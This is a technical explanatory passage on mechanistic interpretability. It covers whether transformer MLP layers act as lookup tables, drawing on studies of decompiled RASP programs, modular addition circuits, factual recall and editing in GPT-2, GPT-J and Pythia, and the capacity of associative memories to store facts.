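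To test a primitive, Huang and colleagues collect 20,000 inputs and outputs of the MLP and fit a matrix that maps the primitive's output to the MLP's output. They then run the whole model with the primitive and matrix in place of the MLP. An input counts as a match only if the modified model's predictions agree with the original's at every position that training scored. They accept the primitive if at least 90% of inputs match.

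If no primitive passes, a person has to interpret the function. The software shows sample inputs next to their effects, such as which output tokens the function makes more likely. Only 19% of the elementwise operations in the published programs were replaced with primitives, so the rest have to be interpreted this way. The inputs are usually vectors of real numbers, unlike the inputs to a module in a Transformer Program, so a reader sees only a sample of them.

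### What Huang and colleagues could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. They count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of inputs with up to 150 tokens, three times the training length.

| | Decompiled | Not decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, model generalises to longer inputs | 8 | 0 |
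| Algorithmic tasks, model does not generalise | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages, model generalises to longer inputs | 9 | 5 |
| Formal languages, model does not generalise | 0 | 3 |

The three failures among the algorithmic tasks were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated tokens. In five formal languages, the model generalised but decompilation failed because Huang and colleagues could not make layer normalisation linear without changing the model's predictions. These five cases therefore provide little evidence about the MLP layers.

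The pattern was less clear across ten models trained per task with different random seeds. On one task, all ten generalised to longer inputs but only seven could be decompiled. On another, two could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised.

Huang and colleagues see their results as the most direct evidence so far that transformers which generalise to longer inputs often implement simple RASP programs. The evidence is weaker for MLP layers, because some of the programs hardly use them. For example, the three-line program for finding the most frequent token has no elementwise operation. Attention computes each token's share, and the largest share determines the answer.

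Failing to generalise to longer inputs does not show that a model relies on a lookup table. Six models were almost perfect at the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs. When Huang and colleagues tried to match them only at the training lengths, they could decompile three. For the other three, making layer normalisation linear still destroyed nearly all agreement with the original model, so these three did not reduce to a short program even on the inputs they handle well.

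One decompiled program contains something like a large table. Its task is to copy a string in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. An elementwise operation combines information about three tokens into a variable with one dimension for every possible triple, so an alphabet of 10 tokens would need 1,000 dimensions. A programmer using Tracr would build a similar variable. But Huang and colleagues also found a program for the same task that uses only attention.

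### Sorting and brackets

A lookup table is a poor description of the MLP layer in the sorting program. Given a list such as 10, 15, 4, 9, the model has to output 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker. After it outputs 4, attention puts weight on the numbers in the list larger than 4, with most on the smallest of them, 9, and some on 10 and 15. The MLP layer receives these weights as a vector with one entry per token and selects the largest entry.

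The list contains no number larger than 15, so after 15 attention spreads widely and the MLP layer promotes the end marker. The library's primitive for selecting the largest entry could not replace the layer, probably because it selects an entry even when none stands out.

A table for this function would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ rows to cover every way of distributing the weights over the vocabulary's 150 numbers, even if each weight had to be a multiple of one tenth. An MLP could compute it with only about one hidden unit per number. For example, each unit could compute ReLU(w − 0.5), where w is the weight on its number. If one weight is above one half, only that number's unit is active, and if none is, the model can fall back on the end marker. The trained layer may do this differently, since Huang and colleagues interpreted it from sample inputs and not from its hidden units.

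In another task, the model reads brackets nested at most four deep and has to predict which symbols may come next. Attention averages over everything so far, which gives the MLP layer the shares of left brackets, right brackets and the start marker. The layer then applies thresholds:

| Text so far | Share of ( | Share of ) | Share of start marker | ( allowed? | ) allowed? | End allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
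| ( | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | yes | yes | no |
| ( ) | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | yes | no | yes |
| ( ( ( ( | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | no | yes | no |

The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share represents a count of one. A left bracket is allowed if the share of left brackets minus the share of right brackets is less than four times the start marker's share. A right bracket is allowed if this difference is positive, and the text may end if it is zero.

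Strings of up to 150 brackets can produce about 370 combinations of shares, and a table would need a row for each. About two thirds of these combinations occur only in strings of more than 50 brackets, which the model never saw in training. The model still got 98.3% of the strings between 101 and 150 tokens completely right, whereas a table missing those rows would have failed on all of them. The thresholds carry over to longer strings because, as in C-RASP, they only compare quantities with each other. Parity cannot be reduced to a few such comparisons.

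### Modular addition

The best-studied counterexample to the lookup-table picture is modular addition, in which a model computes (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. In RASP this is a single elementwise operation once attention has brought both numbers to the same position. For p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs, so Tracr's table would need 12,769 hidden units. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that learned the task with 512 hidden units, about 25 times fewer.

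The model trained on only 30% of the pairs. At first it learned just these pairs and did poorly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump known as grokking. If the final model had stored each answer separately, it could not have computed the answers for the 70% of pairs it had not seen.

The model instead represents numbers as positions on circles, like the hours on a clock face. On a circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next turns by an angle of

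w = 2πk/113

Adding a and b means turning by both angles. A full turn returns to the starting point, so multiples of 113 don't change the endpoint. For example, 100 + 50 = 150 ends at the same point as 37, its remainder when divided by 113.

The input to the model contains cos(wa), sin(wa) and the same for b. Attention and the MLP layer compute the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as

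cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

A single circle is not enough, because wrong answers can come very close. Nanda and colleagues found that their main model uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 is nearly as good as the correct one at frequency 14, but not at all of the others. If all five count equally, the scores are:

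| Frequency | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Answer off by 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

Several results support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the model's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those scores with this sum, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

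The model did resemble a table earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues distinguish three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then gradually builds the circular mechanism while the memorised answers are still there, and finally loses those answers. Weight decay, which keeps pushing all weights towards zero during training, removes them. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only in the last phase, although the circular mechanism already exists by then. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which replicated the result for p = 113, describes the memorised answers as noise that interferes with the general algorithm until they are gone.

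Without weight decay or other regularisation, the network never reached the general solution. An MLP layer's behaviour can therefore depend on how and for how long it was trained, as well as on the task. Even while memorising, this network did not need one hidden unit per entry. It fitted about 3,800 training pairs with 512 hidden units, although the embeddings and attention heads may have contributed.

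### An MLP layer as numerical integration

Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP layer's output contains the cosine and sine of w(a + b), but not how the hidden ReLU units produce them. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how they do so in a simpler model. Their model also has 512 hidden units, but p is 59, and the attention weights are fixed so that the MLP layer always receives the average of the vectors for a and b.

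On each circle, the average of two points lies in the direction halfway between them. If a is at 20 degrees and b is at 60, their average is at 40 degrees, but the point for a + b is at 80, so the MLP layer has to double the angle.

Each hidden unit responds mostly to a single frequency and has a preferred direction φ on that circle. Its activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(s − φ)), where s = w(a + b)/2 is the direction of the average. The unit is therefore most active when the average points in its preferred direction and inactive when it points the opposite way. Yip and colleagues found that each unit's output points at twice its preferred angle. A unit with a preferred angle of 40 degrees raises the scores of answers near 80 degrees and lowers those on the opposite side.

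With infinitely many units spread evenly around the circle, their combined effect on the score of answer c would be an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is highest for the correct answer, as required. A real layer has finitely many units, so it approximates the integral by a sum, in the same way that one can estimate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each hidden unit is one rectangle.

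A small example shows how well this works. Suppose 16 units have evenly spaced preferred directions, and the average points exactly in one of them. For the correct answer, the units contribute as follows:

| Distance from the average's direction | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0.924 | 0.707 | 0.383 | 0 |
| Output weight for the correct answer | 1 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 | varies |
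| Contribution | 1 | 0.653 | 0 | −0.271 | 0 |

The columns from 22.5° to 67.5° count twice because there is a unit on each side. The contributions add to about 1.76. Multiplying this sum by the width of a rectangle, 2π/16, gives 0.693. The exact integral is 0.667, so 16 units already come within 4% of it.

In Yip and colleagues' main model, the sums for the four frequencies were off by 3% to 5% on average. For one frequency, the typical gap between neighbouring directions suggests about 116 hidden units. If these were evenly spaced and equally weighted, the error would be below 0.1%, so most of the actual error probably comes from uneven spacing and weights.

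In a Tracr table for p = 59, each hidden unit would be active for only one of the 3,481 input pairs, and removing it would erase one answer. Each unit in the trained layer is active for roughly half of the pairs, and removing it would slightly change the scores for all of those pairs. The trained layer also doesn't need more units just because there are more pairs, as long as its approximation stays accurate enough to tell the answers apart.

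Yip and colleagues also object to tables as explanations. Running an MLP layer on every possible input describes its behaviour completely, but they consider this equivalent to not understanding how it works. They want an explanation that guarantees something about all inputs with much less computation. Using the integral, they derived an upper bound on the error by going through the hidden units once, without trying any inputs. The bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. This is well above the true error of 3% to 5%, so the integral does not yet fully explain why the layer is so accurate.

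In the basic account, a frequency cannot contribute to the answer when a and b are on opposite sides of its circle, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. Yip and colleagues found that most hidden units also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. These weaker responses add most to the correct answer's score when the main frequency fails. They make the model's scores more like those of Nanda and colleagues' model, which do not depend on the distance between a and b.

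To test how general the mechanism is, Yip and colleagues trained 151 models with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every hidden unit they considered had the same main frequency in its input and output. Those 100 models used 358 frequencies, and the approximation errors were below 10% for 82% of these. The account therefore fits most of the models, but it applies only to models with fixed attention, and Nanda and colleagues' model had learned attention.

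### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models learn addition from text, along with other skills. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then traced which features led to the answer.

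The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the size of the sum and the other to determine its last digit. On the second path, a feature that was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call this a lookup table feature and compare it to the single-digit addition table that many people memorize. Combining the estimate, "somewhere around 92", with the last digit, 5, gives 95.

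A full table for adding two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits has only 100. Each entry in the smaller table covers 100 pairs of numbers, so the model can use it for pairs that it never saw together in training. The model also uses the same features in texts that contain no explicit sum, for example to predict the year a journal volume appeared. A good ALTA program similarly splits a task into parts that each need only a few rules.

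However, the features belong to the substitute, whose training favours having only a few separate units active at once. Claude's own hidden units might compute the last digit in a more distributed way, perhaps on a circle with ten positions, and the substitute could still split the result into cases that look like table entries. The study is good evidence that Claude treats last digits separately from size, but weaker evidence that its MLP layers store the digit sums one by one.

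## How trained language models recall facts through MLP layers

Which sport an athlete plays follows hardly any pattern that could shorten a lookup table, unlike the last digit of a sum. Tracr would store these facts in one MLP layer, with one hidden unit per athlete that responds only to the exact name and writes a single answer. Trained language models often recall such facts, and experiments since 2020 make it possible to check whether they share each of these properties.

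### From a name to an answer

Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model should continue with "basketball". Neither half of the name is enough, since there are other Michaels and other Jordans, and the answer has to appear at "of", several positions after the name. Models like GPT-2 seem to get there in three steps:

1. Attention heads in the first layers copy "Michael" to the position of "Jordan".
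2. Early MLP layers add information about Michael Jordan to the residual stream at that position.
3. Later attention heads carry the sport to the last position.

The best evidence for the first step comes from a study of athletes' names, described below. The best evidence for the other two steps comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. They prevented the last position from attending to certain earlier positions in a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about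 what the prompt asks for before it receives information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues examined the information held at the end of a subject's name by converting the vector there into scores for all tokens in the vocabulary. For "Joe Montana", the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". They then measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose from layer to layer to nearly 50%. Averaging the initial vectors of the name's tokens gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the information must enter later. They also set the outputs of ten consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero at this position and found that the early MLP layers were the main source of this information.

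This step differs from a lookup in a table with one row per fact. The model reads from left to right, so when it processes "Jordan" it has not yet reached the words that specify a sport, a team or a college. It looks up many attributes at once, using only the subject as the key. A lookup table could do the same with one long row per subject, but a separate step would then have to select the attribute that answers a particular question.

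Geva and colleagues found that attention heads extract the requested attribute in about 70% of the predictions. The weights of these heads often contain mappings from subjects to attributes, so the MLP layers are probably not the only place where facts are stored. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) find that several independent mechanisms contribute to this extraction step and that their contributions add up to the correct answer, for example after "The Colosseum is in the country of". If one mechanism raised the scores of both "Rome" and "Italy" and another raised those of all countries, "Italy" would have the highest score even though neither mechanism had raised only its score. In Tracr's table, by contrast, the active row alone determines the answer.

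### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that MLP layers store associations is older than these experiments. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer's computation as a sum over its hidden units:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The key-value description renames the parts of an MLP layer without changing the computation. Hidden unit i's column of W₁ is called a key, kᵢ, and its row of W₂ is called a value, vᵢ. The layer adds each value in proportion to how well its key matches the input. Earlier networks with an explicit memory worked almost the same way, but they scaled the match scores to sum to 1. An MLP layer does not scale its scores this way, so any number of its memories can be fully active together.

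Tracr's two-input table is a special case in which each key matches exactly one pair of inputs. To find out what the keys match in a trained model, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 hidden units from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each unit, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. Every unit had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6, so each of these keys covers a whole class of inputs, and often more than one. For example, a unit in layer 5 responded to text ending in the word "press" and to text about news media, and one in layer 16 responded to descriptions of television programmes.

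The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, at most 3.5% of units most strongly promoted the token that actually came next in their strongest example. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it leaves most values unexplained. In the lower ten layers the figure was close to zero, possibly because those layers encode information differently.

A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 hidden units. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the layer as a whole promoted most was not the top token of any single unit. When it matched some unit's top token, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual units may store very common patterns. If so, the units that most resemble table rows store frequent phrases and are unlikely to store a rare fact about an athlete. The experiments, however,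 covered word prediction in general and did not test facts separately.

### Tracing and editing single facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model retrieves a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually stops predicting the answer, "Seattle". The third repeats the noisy run but restores one internal vector to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector must carry information about the answer.

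On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts when they process the end of the subject's name, and conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

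Meng and colleagues tested this by rewriting facts in the model. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats W₂ as an associative memory, which stores many key-answer pairs on top of one another in the same weights. Each key is the pattern of activity across all the hidden units, which they point out differs from the earlier view that each unit has its own key.

A layer with two hidden units shows how the edit works. Suppose one subject activates the units at strengths (1, 2) and another at (2, 1). To raise an answer's score by 3 for the first subject only, one can change the two outgoing weights by −1 and +2. For the first subject the score changes by −1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 3, and for the second by −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0. Both subjects use both units, and yet the edit reaches only one of them. In general ROME replaces the matrix W with

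W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where k is the subject's key, Λ is proportional to the difference between the desired output and the current one, and C records which hidden units tend to be active together. (The formula treats keys and outputs as columns, so W is the transpose of W₂.) With many more subjects than hidden units, no edit can leave all the others exactly as they were. ROME therefore keeps the disturbance small on average, with C estimated from Wikipedia text. In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before the edits and 99.8% after them.

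At the time, this seemed to confirm that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the evidence from tracing and editing agrees for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each one in nine different layers. If editing works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best where tracing found that fact.

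Facts with stronger tracing effects were not easier to edit with ROME. In layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made in this model, they were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME also achieved an average score above 96% in every layer tested except the last, although tracing placed many facts outside the layers that people normally edit.

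Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit can probably succeed by adding a new answer that outweighs the old one, wherever the old one came from. ROME's success shows that an MLP layer can hold an association without a dedicated hidden unit, but not that training stored the original fact in that layer. Causal tracing cannot assign a fact to a single layer either, because in practice it restores several neighbouring layers at once.

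### The sports of 1,500 athletes

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is the most thorough attempt to find the lookup itself. The team tried to explain, down to the individual hidden unit, how a model retrieves one kind of fact: which sport an athlete plays. They studied Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model with 2.8 billion parameters and the smallest they found that could correctly name the sports of many athletes.

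The Google DeepMind team started with several thousand athletes and kept 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and whose sport the model predicted with over 50% probability. Each prompt first stated that Tiger Woods plays golf, to make clear that the answer should be a sport, and then asked about the athlete. The model may have guessed some of these sports correctly by luck, since a guess among three sports is often right.

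They then removed everything that the model did not need for this task. One attention head in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the name, and a simple linear classifier built from its weights can replace the rest of the model. Reading the sport earlier, and removing more parts, cost some accuracy:

| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% (by selection) |
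| Linear classifier at layer 16 | 98% |
| Same classifier at layer 6 | about 90% |
| Also without the earlier text, and without attention from layer 2 on | 85% |
| Also without MLP layer 1 | 81% |

Removing either attention layer 0 or attention layer 1 left the model unable to find the sport. These two layers combine the parts of the name. When a name has exactly two tokens, they do little more than add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. On a filtered set of such names, these five layers alone produced the correct sport 86% of the time.

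The lookup therefore takes several MLP layers where Tracr would need one. Accuracy improves gradually across these layers, so the answer doesn't appear at any single layer. Lack of space cannot be why the lookup is spread out, because the five layers have about 50,000 hidden units, or 33 for each athlete in the study, although those units also have to support the rest of the model's knowledge.

### Looking for rows among the hidden units

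The Google DeepMind team first considered a hypothesis very close to Tracr's table, which they call single-step detokenization. The simplest hidden unit for Michael Jordan would compute

ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1)

which is exactly Tracr's unit for a pair of inputs. Since one unit per athlete would be wasteful, their version lets each unit recognise several athletes and each athlete use several units. All of them work in parallel, straight from the two parts of the name, and write everything the model knows about the athlete.

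Cutting the connections between pairs of the five MLP layers, by replacing what passed along them with its average, reduced performance considerably, especially for connections starting at layer 2. This suggests that some of the layers depend on the output of others, which they should not do if the units work in parallel.

The team tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, such as his sport, college and shirt number, while disabling the hidden units one at a time. The units that mattered mostly differed from fact to fact, although they should have been the same because recognising an athlete's name is the same task each time. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

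In a third test, the Google DeepMind team checked whether the units that influence the answer most directly are the ones that combine the names. To measure how much a unit responds to the combination, beyond its response to each name separately, they took its activation on "Michael Jordan", subtracted its average on other Jordans and its average on other Michaels, and added its average on names with neither part. For Tracr's unit, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A unit that adds 2 for "Michael" and 3 for "Jordan" gives 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0. In the median case, only about 23% of this response arose in the unit's own nonlinearity. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier layers had done part of the combining. The team had to make many choices in setting up this test and do not want to rely on it too heavily, but its result agrees with those of the other two.

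Under their second hypothesis, hash and lookup, the first few layers would give each full name a code that looks random and has nothing in common with the codes of similar names, and later layers would map these codes to sports. The first few layers might do this because a hidden unit that adds up evidence from the first name and surname cannot respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. A linear map could not reproduce Tracr's 3 by 4 table for the same reason.

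A classifier trained to predict the sport of some athletes and tested on others improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. If the layers before the lookup produced only a random code, the classifier should have done no better than chance there, because such a code contains no information about the sport. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for the names of real athletes than for other combinations of the same first names and surnames, whereas pure hashing should treat all names alike. But the layers did break up the simple sum of the two names, with outputs 60% to 70% of the way from a perfectly additive response to one with no additive structure.

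The Google DeepMind team reject the strict version of this hypothesis. They think a partial version may be true but found it very hard to test. Either way, names match their keys to varying degrees. Unknown names produce smaller outputs from these layers than known names do, whereas a name without a row in a Tracr table produces no output.

One hidden unit with a recognisable role, unit 6045 in layer 5, is more active on baseball players than on other athletes. In random pairs of one baseball player and one other athlete, its activation is higher for the baseball player 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The unit partly amplifies evidence for baseball that earlier layers have already found, but it still separated the athletes fairly well (83%) after the team removed that evidence from its input. Unlike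 a row in a compiled table, which has one key, this unit has hundreds of keys for one answer. It was also active on text unrelated to baseball, such as the word "External" in "External links".

### Many imperfect tables added together

The search for readable intermediate steps may have been hopeless from the start. The Google DeepMind team argue that in a task of pure memorisation, no property shared by several inputs helps to predict the answer. Researchers can find angles inside a model that has learned modular addition, but when a model memorises athletes' sports, anything it computes between name and answer is either irrelevant, like the fact that the first name is George, or an arbitrary mixture of individual athletes.

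Each hidden unit can still count as a lookup table, because it has a definite activation for every athlete, and the network's output is a sum of such tables. An invented example with three units shows how the sum can be right when no unit is. Positive totals mean baseball, and negative ones mean basketball:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Brett (baseball) | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
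| Aaron Judge (baseball) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| LeBron James (basketball) | 2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Tim Duncan (basketball) | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

No single column separates the two sports. Unit 1, for example, pushes the total further toward baseball for LeBron James than for Aaron Judge. Training only has to make the totals correct, so the individual numbers may mean nothing on their own.

The Google DeepMind team acknowledge that the same description would fit a network that has learned a general rule, but they claim that no better description exists for memorised facts. Their failure to find one in Pythia is consistent with this claim but doesn't prove it, because for every hypothesis they rejected, they left similar ones untested. Their task also wasn't pure memorisation, since some surnames make the sport easy to guess and the cultural origin of a name may help a little. A model can have readable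 steps for such rules of thumb and still need to memorise the exceptions.

### Attribution graphs and other recent evidence

More recent work often replaces the hidden units with a transcoder, a substitute for MLP layers like the one Lindsey and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this method to models that also take images. It defines the strength of a connection as the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight between the two features, with attention patterns and nonlinearities fixed at their values for the prompt. Each graph covers only one prompt, and its features are those of the transcoder rather than the original MLP layers.

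*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses transcoders on 100 prompts about capitals in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Each prompt requires two facts in a row. For example, one asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The attribution graph for this prompt should include a group of features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions. The answer to the first lookup then becomes the key for the second, much as in Tracr's nested tables, so recall can look fairly orderly at the level of features.

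For comparison, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also builds graphs from the model's own hidden units, keeping the 150 most influential for each prompt. These units can have negative activations, and a unit may respond to different things when its activation is positive than when it is negative, so the paper describes the two cases separately. A unit that needs two descriptions does not fit well into a lookup table where each row has a single key.

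Hidden units can still be readable. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returns to the key-value view and argues for the claim in its title. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break a model's activations down into features, whereas transcoders approximate what a layer does to its input. But a unit can have a clear topic without storing a fact, as the unit for television programmes shows.

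*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised version of recall in which an MLP layer first combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the person. The weights from this feature then add all the facts the model stores about him. Such a layer would be a lookup table with one row per person and many answers in each row. The paper presents this as a simplification, because superposition would spread the feature over many hidden units. The way Pythia recalls facts about athletes suggests that using a single layer is also a simplification.

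Recent experiments support a central role for MLP layers in some models but not all. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) switches off the MLP layers in one span of consecutive layers at a time and measures how much less likely the factual tokens become. MLP layers affected these tokens more than attention did, and the difference in effect between factual tokens and function words was larger for MLP layers. Testing spans of layers is consistent with the gradual lookup in Pythia.

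*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that the early MLP layers mattered most for recalling facts in GPT-type models, as in the older work. In Alibaba's Qwen-type models, the early attention layers mattered more, and the paper concludes that these models store facts mainly there. But the attention layers may instead deliver the parts of a name that the MLP layers need. In Pythia, removing the first attention layers also ruined recall, although the MLP layers did the lookup. Telling the two explanations apart in Qwen would require a step-by-step reduction like the one the Google DeepMind team carried out on Pythia.

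## How many parameters it takes to store a fact

The experiments on Pythia can't show how much space a single fact needs, because the hidden units that look up sports also store much of the model's other knowledge. The space is easier to calculate for an invented set of facts. Suppose a model has to store one fact about each of 100,000 subjects, with each answer picked at random from 1,000 possibilities. The facts then have no pattern that a formula or a short list of rules could exploit.

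### Four sizes for the same table

A one-hot table in Tracr's style gives every subject its own dimension and its own hidden unit. W₁ then has 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns, or 10¹⁰ weights, and W₂ adds 100,000 × 1,000 = 10⁸. Each unit reads one subject and writes one answer, so only 2 × 10⁵ weights are nonzero. (For a single categorical input, Tracr itself would use one hidden unit per answer. This leaves 1,000 units and about 10⁸ weights, of which about 10⁵ are nonzero.)

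Trained models represent each subject as a dense vector, with nonzero numbers in most dimensions of the residual stream, rather than giving it a dimension of its own. The residual stream might have 1,000 dimensions, and random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If they all have length 1, the dot product of two of them is typically about ±0.03, and the closest pair among 100,000 reaches only about 0.2. A hidden unit can therefore recognise a single subject by computing ReLU(x · k − 0.5), where k is the subject's vector. Each unit has 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, so 100,000 units have 2 × 10⁸ weights.

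The minimum is much lower. There are 1,000^(100,000) possible sets of answers, and the weights must have a different setting for each. This takes 100,000 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10⁶ bits, or about 10 bits per fact. In a series of experiments described below, trained transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 5 × 10⁵ parameters would be enough.

| | Weights | Weights per fact |
|---|---|---|
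| One-hot vectors, one hidden unit per subject | 10¹⁰ | 100,000 |
| Dense vectors, one hidden unit per subject | 2 × 10⁸ | 2,000 |
| Nonzero weights of the one-hot table | 2 × 10⁵ | 2 |
| 10⁶ bits at 2 bits per parameter | 5 × 10⁵ | 5 |

The one-hot table contains no more information than the minimum. As in Tracr's two-input tables, only the outgoing weights depend on what the table stores. For each subject, one of 1,000 outgoing weights is 1, and specifying which one takes 10 bits. In the dense version, each unit uses 1,000 outgoing weights to store an answer that would fit in 10 bits, and it does nothing for the other 99,999 subjects.

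These counts leave out the vectors for the subjects and answers. A separate vector of 1,000 numbers for every subject would take another 10⁸ parameters. A language model can avoid most of these extra parameters by assembling a name's vector from the token vectors it already needs. Theoretical work on fact storage usually assumes the vectors are given.

### Storing facts on top of one another

To get closer to the minimum, each weight has to serve many facts. An associative memory does this with a single matrix. If subject x has the vector eₓ, answer y has the vector u_y, and f(x) is the correct answer for x, the matrix is

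W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

Each term is a full matrix that turns one subject's vector into its answer's vector, and W is the sum of all of them. To answer a question about x, the model multiplies eₓ by W and compares the result with every answer's vector. The score of answer y is

u_y · (Weₓ) = Σ_z (u_y · u_f(z)) (e_z · eₓ)

Every stored fact contributes to this score in proportion to how much its subject overlaps with x and how much its answer overlaps with y. Contributions from the other facts are interference.

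A small case uses the three directions from the earlier example of superposition, 120 degrees apart in a plane, as the vectors of three subjects, A, B and C. Their answers, a, b and c, use the same directions, so any two different vectors overlap by −0.5. When the question is about A, the scores are:

| Stored fact | Overlap of its subject with A | Adds to the score of a | Adds to the score of b |
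|---|---|---|---|
| A has answer a | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B has answer b | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| C has answer c | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1.5 | −0.75 |

Answer c also scores −0.75, so a has the highest score. The correct answer also scores highest for the other two subjects, so a matrix with four weights has stored three facts. With one-hot vectors, two dimensions could represent only two subjects.

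This arrangement is so symmetrical that the interference helps the correct answer. With random vectors, interference can help or hurt it. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how many facts such a memory can hold before interference causes mistakes. If each subject has a different answer and all vectors are random, a d × d matrix can store N facts as long as d² exceeds N by a factor that grows only as a power of log N. The number of facts it can store is therefore nearly proportional to its number of weights. With one-hot vectors, it can store at most d facts.

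Their proof looks at the margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds that of a particular wrong answer. On average the margin is 1, because the interference averages out to zero. Its variance is about

2/d + 2N/d²

If d² is large enough compared with N, each margin is so unlikely to be negative that, with high probability, none is negative across all N subjects and all their wrong answers.

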